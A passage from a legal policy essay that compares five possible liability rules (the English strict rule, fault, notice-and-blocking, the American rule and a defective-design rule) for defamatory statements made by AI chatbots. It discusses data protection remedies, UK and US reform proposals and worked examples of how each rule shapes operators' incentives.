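The regulator cannot award compensation, so somebody who lost a job would still have to go to court or negotiate. Claimants can rely on both defamation and data protection law, and the longer time limit for data protection claims makes them attractive to people who discover an output late. In *Pacini v Dow Jones* (2024), the High Court ruled that a data protection claim over old newspaper articles should not be struck out merely because it resembled a libel claim that was out of time.

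Newspapers have an exemption that chatbot operators would struggle to use. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, a controller processing data for journalism can disregard the accuracy duty if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that complying would be incompatible with journalism. Academic, artistic and literary work receives the same protection. Operators face the same difficulty with the required belief as they do with the public interest defence in libel. In *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), the High Court also held that Google's search business was not journalism. In the bribery example, an operator could instead argue that the statement is accurate and that users' freedom of information outweighs a demand for erasure.

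Data protection law does not protect companies, so the Munich publishers and Wolf River Electric could not have used it. It does not protect the dead either, and they also have no claim for libel in England.

Correction is the most attractive remedy in data protection law but also the hardest to deliver, because developers cannot reliably correct one fact in a model. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name, and he demanded that it delete two of its models. Binns and Edwards doubt that one person's complaint could achieve this, and suggest weighing the harm to the person against the cost of the remedy. They also discuss unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training texts without retraining the model from scratch. They think it may work best for people like Binns, who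 appear in enough texts for a model to have learned about them but not in so many that removing those texts would damage the model.

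## Possible rules for AI libel compared

A legislature that wanted a special rule for libels by language models could change the burden of proof, the role of fault, or the moment at which liability begins. This section compares five possible rules to show how much each choice matters. For simplicity, the comparison is limited to cases where the operator is a publisher, the output has seriously harmed the claimant's reputation, and the operator has no privilege and no defence based on belief.

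| Rule | Truth or falsity | Fault | When liability begins | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full English rule | Operator must prove truth | Irrelevant | First output | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
| Fault rule | Operator must prove truth | Claimant must prove it to get damages | First output for an injunction, first careless output for damages | Injunction, plus damages if there was fault |
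| Notice rule | Operator must prove truth | Irrelevant | First repetition after notice and a short period to block it | Damages for repetitions, plus an injunction |
| American rule | Claimant must prove falsity | Claimant must prove negligence, or actual malice if a public figure | First output published with that fault | Damages |
| Design rule | Claimant must prove falsity | Claimant must prove a defective design instead | First output caused by the defect | Damages |

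An English court would probably apply the full English rule to a chatbot's operator today. The UKJT statement supports leaving the existing law in place. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special liability regime. That conclusion is only about whether the law can deal with the harms, so a judge could accept it and still think the presumption of falsity is bad policy.

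Mishcon de Reya reports that, under the final statement, anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication counts as a publisher. A company is more likely to count as one if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. An AI overview fits that description well, but a chatbot's answer fits it less well because only one member of the public receives it.

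In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Gregory Dickinson argues more broadly that new technology should be left to the ordinary law, because legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop and large companies tend to shape special rules in their own favour. However, the ordinary law of libel imposes strict liability in England and requires proof of fault in New York. Dickinson's argument therefore supports keeping the existing law in both places, but does not show which is better.

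Under the fault rule, the operator still has to prove that the statement is true. A claimant has to show that someone was careless to get damages, but not to get an injunction. German law comes closest to this, and Justice Stevens defended the same combination for damages in his *Hepps* dissent. A variant would presume that the operator was careless unless it proved otherwise, as data protection law does for compensation.

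Under the notice rule, the operator pays nothing for outputs that appeared before anyone complained. The complaint must give the exact words, roughly when they appeared, and why they are false. The operator then has a fixed period, say seven days, to stop them. After that, it is liable for every output that repeats the accusation, however hard it tried to prevent this, unless it proves the accusation true. Volokh has proposed something similar for American law, which Margot Kaminski describes on the legal review site Jotwell as "notice-and-blocking". His version would be more lenient towards a company that tried to block the accusation and failed, since American claimants must still prove fault. Australian courts have treated search engines in much the same way, holding Google liable for what it left in place after complaints.

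The American rule is existing US law on statements about matters of public concern. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Hepps* is the best-known argument for it. American courts are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, so damages are the main remedy.

### A test of defective design

The design rule is Nina Brown's proposal, with some details filled in. Brown would ask whether the developer designed the model in a way that made defamatory statements likely. Kaminski's review lists Brown's examples of possible defects, such as training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system. A claimant would identify a precaution that the developer left out, and show that it was feasible at a reasonable cost and would probably have prevented the false statement.

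How demanding this is depends on what "defective" means. Many American courts compare a design's risks with its benefits, which makes the test much like negligence. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect, and a careful manufacturer's product can fail that test. If people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will never invent a criminal conviction, every invented conviction shows a defect, and the design rule becomes almost as strict as the English one. If they are entitled to expect only that such errors are rare, the accountant must find a specific flaw in a system whose workings she cannot see.

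Kaminski doubts that Brown's proposal would survive in the US Supreme Court. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind to protect lawful speech that is close to being unlawful. Brown's proposal would let a public figure win without proving actual malice, and the Court might see it as a way round the Constitution. English law has no equivalent obstacle.

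The same review discusses Jane Bambauer's suggestion that courts might compare a developer to the parent of a precocious child who wanders off. A parent may be liable for negligent supervision, so a court would examine what the developer did to find and reduce recurring harms. Bambauer was writing about physical injury. For libel, her comparison fits the fault rule better than the design rule, because it covers the company's conduct after release as well as what it built.

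Unlike the other four rules, the design rule could make a developer liable even if it is not a publisher. Google could be liable for a defect in Gemma even if another business ran the copy that produced the defamatory statement. The claimant might then have a solvent defendant when she would otherwise have none, but developers would have to worry about the outputs of models run by people they had never dealt with.

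### Proposals for reform

UK reform work has concentrated on AI liability in general. The Law Commission, which advises on changing the law of England and Wales, published its 2025 paper to encourage discussion and deliberately made no proposals. The paper ended by raising the "potentially radical option" of giving some AI systems legal personality. A claimant could then sue the system itself, but would recover nothing unless the law also required the system to have assets or insurance.

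The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault for death, injury and some property damage caused by defective products. According to the law firm CMS, the Act doesn't cover chatbots supplied purely as software. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products, including those that people download, and to clarify who is liable when someone has substantially modified a product after supply. A court could also presume that a product was defective if evidence was exceptionally difficult to obtain, unless the producer rebutted this.

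These proposals contain much of what a design rule would need, but the Law Commission's key proposals omit damage to reputation, which matters most for libel. They mention psychiatric harm and corrupted data. The accountant might have a claim if the false statement about her conviction made her ill, but probably not if she only lost clients. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its recommendations late that year.

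Two parliamentary committees have also considered liability for AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which in libel could be either the developer or the operator. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's regulation of AI.

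American proposals differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. A 2023 Senate bill cited by Henderson and colleagues would have made clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. This would have removed a possible defence, but claimants would still have had to prove falsity and fault. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims when professionals use their models, if the developers publish information about those models. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, but the senators' main concern was cyberattacks.

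Goldberg worried that there would be too little liability. He thought American courts and legislatures had become much more comfortable granting immunity than they were for most of the twentieth century. The recent bills suggest that the politics are now less one-sided than he feared.

### Arguments for the English approach

The operator sells the answers and decides how the product works, while the accountant gets nothing from a stranger's conversation about her. It seems fair for the operator to pay for the damage, and having to pay gives it a reason to prevent more. Volokh's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Justice White making a similar point about newspapers, that other businesses "must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business". The Law Commission gives a related reason for strict product liability, which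 is that it places responsibility on the companies best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

The best reply to the argument from profit is that the company keeps only a small part of the value it creates. Most of the benefit of a good answer goes to the user, and some goes to other people, as when a family avoids a dishonest builder. A company that must pay for all the harm but receives only a fraction of the benefit will withhold some answers worth giving. The argument is also weak against a developer that gives its model away.

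Another argument for strict liability is that fault can be hard to prove. The Law Commission warns that a victim may have to establish why an AI system produced an output, which can require expensive experts and may be impossible even for them. The company may also withhold the technical details as trade secrets. Under strict liability, Mark Walters would not have needed an expert to answer OpenAI's evidence about the care it had taken.

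A legislature could solve much of this problem by making the operator prove that it took care, since the operator has the test results and knows which safeguards it considered. The victim's difficulty in proving fault is therefore a reason to shift the burden of proof, but it does not by itself justify making a careful company pay. Strict liability still has a practical advantage, because if care is a defence, the operator can produce thousands of pages about its testing, and the accountant will need an expert to find out what is missing.

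Neither change would help her find the users who read the false answer. She would face that difficulty under the serious harm test whatever the rule on fault.

Supporters of the English approach can also point out that there may be nobody else to sue. No human wrote the false claim that the accountant had a conviction, so if the operator is not liable, she bears the whole loss. The Law Commission's general answer to such arguments is that the law already leaves some harm uncompensated, and a gap matters only if it is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability. For example, a pedestrian hit by a driver who has a sudden, unforeseeable heart attack may get nothing from the driver.

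The comparison with the driver is fairly weak, however, because the driver had no reason to expect the heart attack, whereas an operator that gives a million answers a day about named people knows that some will be false. The Law Commission raises the same difficulty for negligence, asking whether every harm from an unpredictable system is foreseeable because everyone expects such systems to do unexpected things. An operator can estimate how many victims there will be and set money aside, which gives the accountant a good case for compensation. The man accused of harassment has a weaker case, because someone else made the accusation and he may be able to sue them.

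### When a company would rather not answer

Suppose a developer that is also the operator earns 1p from each answer about a named person, and each answer is worth 10p to the user. If one answer in 1,000 brings a liability of £50, the expected liability is 5p an answer. Ignoring its other costs, the developer loses an average of 4p an answer, so it refuses to answer. If £50 also measures the harm done by a false answer, the average answer is worth 10p to the user and does 5p of harm to the person described, so society loses when the developer refuses.

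The liability of £50 is an average per false answer, so it is not directly comparable with Garrett's £70,000. The average would be £50 if one in every thousand false answers led to a claim costing £50,000 and the others led to none.

With the other figures unchanged, the developer will answer only if fewer than one answer in 5,000 brings liability, but the answers are worth giving as long as the rate is below one in 500. Strict liability therefore causes harmful refusals when the rate is between those two figures. If only one answer in 10,000 brought liability, the expected cost would be 0.5p per answer and the developer would answer.

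The result also assumes that the developer cannot raise its price. If it charged 6p, it would cover the liability and make a penny, and the user would still be 4p better off. A subscription service might be able to raise its price, but a search engine with free overviews would find it harder. The result further assumes that the developer cannot tell risky questions from safe ones. If most of the risk came from questions about crime, it could refuse those and still answer questions about football results.

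The most doubtful assumption is that the liability equals the harm. Many victims never discover what a chatbot told somebody about them. If only a tenth of the harm led to compensation, the expected liability would be 0.5p, and the developer would keep answering even if the answers did more harm than good. The presumption of falsity can have the opposite effect and discourage true answers, because a company may have to pay for a true statement it cannot prove.

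Now suppose that an automatic check costs 0.2p an answer and removes 90 per cent of the errors. The developer's average profit per answer depends on the rule:

| | No check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −4p | 0.3p |
| Liability for fault, if skipping the check is careless | −4p | 0.8p |
| No liability | 1p | 0.8p |

The check costs 0.2p and reduces the expected liability from 5p to 0.5p. Under strict liability, the developer buys the check and starts answering. Under fault-based liability, it does the same but keeps an extra 0.5p because it doesn't have to compensate the people harmed by the remaining errors. With no liability, it skips the check, which saves 0.2p but leaves the errors in.

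A fault requirement can therefore lead a developer to take the same precaution as strict liability would, provided that some victims can prove the developer skipped it. If only one victim in ten could prove this, skipping the check would still cost the developer 0.5p an answer in liability, more than twice the price of the check.

The notice rule does worse here. If 2 per cent of the false answers are repetitions after a complaint, the expected liability without the check is only 0.1p. The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend 0.2p preventing errors, and will instead wait for complaints and deal with those.

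A check can also block good answers by mistake. If it blocked 5 per cent of them, users would lose about 0.5p an answer on average, but the developer would lose only 0.05p in revenue. The developer would therefore have little reason to pay for a more precise check, even if its benefits would clearly exceed its cost.

### Silence, name blocks and the total cost

Volokh expects companies that fear lawsuits to limit what their models say, at least about real people, and so to withhold accurate information. The danger is greatest for statements about powerful people, who can afford lawyers and have the most to hide.

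An AI company also cannot easily limit its precautions to statements about private individuals. Volokh points out that a reporter usually knows whether a story concerns a public official, whereas an AI company may be unable to make its model reliably distinguish officials from other people. Precautions meant to protect an accountant could then make answers about ministers vaguer too.

The best reply is that people can usually read about a minister's conduct somewhere other than an AI answer. If a newspaper has investigated the bribes, its article remains online with its own public interest defence, and the operator can link to it without repeating the accusation. That still helps, but less than it did when every search returned a list of links. A user who asks a chatbot whether the minister has ever faced allegations, and gets a bland biography, may not look further.

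ChatGPT's name blocks show that over-removal is a risk, but they are poor evidence that strict liability was the cause. Brian Hood had complained under Australian law, but OpenAI also blocked the names of Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, who would have found it very difficult to win under American law. A fault requirement evidently does not stop a company from using a crude block when that is the easiest way to avoid trouble.

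The fault rule would not protect the bribery allegation either, because the bribe-taker could still get an injunction. To protect it, a legislature would have to change the burden of proof or create a defence that applied to injunctions as well as damages.

Volokh also worries about the total cost, since each claim is expensive to defend even if the company wins. Juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and courts may extend a sensible first ruling into a much harsher one. If insurers then refused to cover AI companies, smaller companies, unlike their richest competitors, could not pay for claims themselves.

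Liability is riskier for a small company than for a large one, even when its average cost is the same share of revenue. Suppose a small company earns £200,000 a year and has a one in ten chance each year of a claim that costs £100,000. Its average cost is £10,000 a year, or 5 per cent of revenue, but a single claim would take half its revenue for the year. A company a thousand times larger would expect about 100 such claims a year, which would also cost about 5 per cent of revenue. If the claims were independent, their number would usually fall between 80 and 120, so the company could budget for them.

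Volokh has a strong reply to this worry. People could raise the same worry about liability for dangerous products, yet American law does not exempt the makers of driverless cars in order to encourage innovation, on the theory that new products should not develop at the expense of the people they injure. Someone who wanted an exemption for libel would have to argue that a damaged reputation matters less than a broken leg. Volokh takes that argument seriously and finds the question hard. A person who cannot get work because a chatbot keeps reporting a false conviction might be worse off than one with a broken leg.

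Strict liability, the English rule, may also be easier to insure than liability for fault. The Law Commission notes that legal uncertainty can prevent companies from getting insurance. An insurer that knows a product's error rate can estimate its losses under strict liability, but under a negligence rule it must also predict what judges will consider reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. Insurers could also charge less for products with better test results, which would reward care even though care is not a defence.

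English law also has some protection against a flood of claims. The serious harm test would stop many of them, and a claimant who loses normally has to pay most of the defendant's costs. Companies sued in the United States usually bear their own costs even when they win, so Volokh's fears about the expense of litigation apply less directly in England.

Open developers are a more difficult case. A developer that releases its model for free earns nothing from each answer, so even a very small liability for what other people's copies produce could lead it to stop releasing models. Under the full English rule, liability probably falls on the businesses that run the model rather than on the developer, because the developer does not publish the answers. Many of these businesses are also small, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks they already bear too much responsibility for decisions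 made by large developers. The design rule would move some of the cost back to the developer, and a sensible version would excuse a developer whose safeguards somebody had removed.

Henderson and colleagues reject both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in particular safety measures. The illustration supports their view where an easy check exists and claimants can prove that a company left it out. It gives less support to requiring proof of fault where only the company holds the evidence, unless the company has to prove that it took care.

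### The test cases under each rule

To apply the rules to the three test cases, suppose that the operator took reasonable care before release and first learned of each statement from a complaint. Suppose also that harassment at work counts as a matter of public concern, so the American rule applies in full.

| | Invented conviction | Disputed accusation | True but unprovable allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
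| Full English rule | Damages from the first output | Damages from the first output | Damages from the first output, although the statement is true |
| Fault rule | Injunction, no damages | Injunction, with damages only if relying on the source was careless | Injunction although the statement is true, with damages only if relying on the source was careless |
| Notice rule | Damages only for repetitions after notice | Damages only for repetitions after notice | Damages only for repetitions after notice, although the statement is true |
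| American rule | No damages, unless the operator handles the complaint carelessly and repeats the statement | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Design rule | Damages only if a feasible design would have prevented the output | Claim fails | Claim fails |

The accountant's case shows the effect of strict liability most clearly. If she lost her job because of the first output, only the full English rule is certain to compensate her. Under the notice rule, she gets nothing for harm before her complaint, and she may not hear about the statement for a long time. If the chatbot gives 100 false answers a year and she discovers them after nine months, about 75 users will already have received one.

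After she complains, the notice rule becomes harsher on a careful operator than the fault rule or the American rule. In the earlier example, a correction reduced the false answers to two a year. The operator would have to pay for those two under the notice rule, assuming they did serious harm, but probably not under the other two rules, because it had made a serious effort to prevent them.

A successful correction can also be evidence against the company. If the operator used a check that was easy to add and would have worked for everyone, the accountant can ask why the product lacked it at launch. She might then recover damages for the earlier answers under the fault rule, the American rule or the design rule. If the operator added a filter for her name, the correction is much weaker evidence, because before she complained nobody could have known that she needed one.

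On proof of truth, none of the five rules protects the man accused of harassment without also protecting the powerful person who took bribes. The full English rule, the fault rule and the notice rule all give the operator a reason to remove both statements, while the American rule and the design rule leave both in place.

Stricter requirements for complaints would not separate innocent complainants from guilty ones. A legislature could make each complainant sign a declaration that the statement is false, with a penalty for lying. An innocent man would sign it honestly, but someone who had taken bribes that nobody can prove would also sign, at little risk, because punishing the lie would require proof of the bribes.

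The quality of the source is a better way to distinguish the two cases. Under the fault rule, a judge deciding on damages can ask whether the operator was careless to rely on an anonymous forum post, and would probably be more lenient if it had summarised a newspaper's investigation. But the injunction would remove both statements. A legislature could avoid this by refusing both damages and an injunction when an output accurately summarises a named publication that investigated the allegation and still stands by it. Parliament already protects fair and accurate summaries of peer-reviewed articles in a similar way.

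With that exception, the operator could keep an overview of the newspaper's report on the bribes but would have to remove one that repeated the forum post. The exception would sometimes protect a false accusation that a newspaper had investigated badly, but the person accused could sue the newspaper, and the operator would lose its protection if the newspaper withdrew the story. The exception would not protect a true allegation that a model generated from training alone, with no source to name. Neither the user nor the judge can tell such an allegation from an invention.
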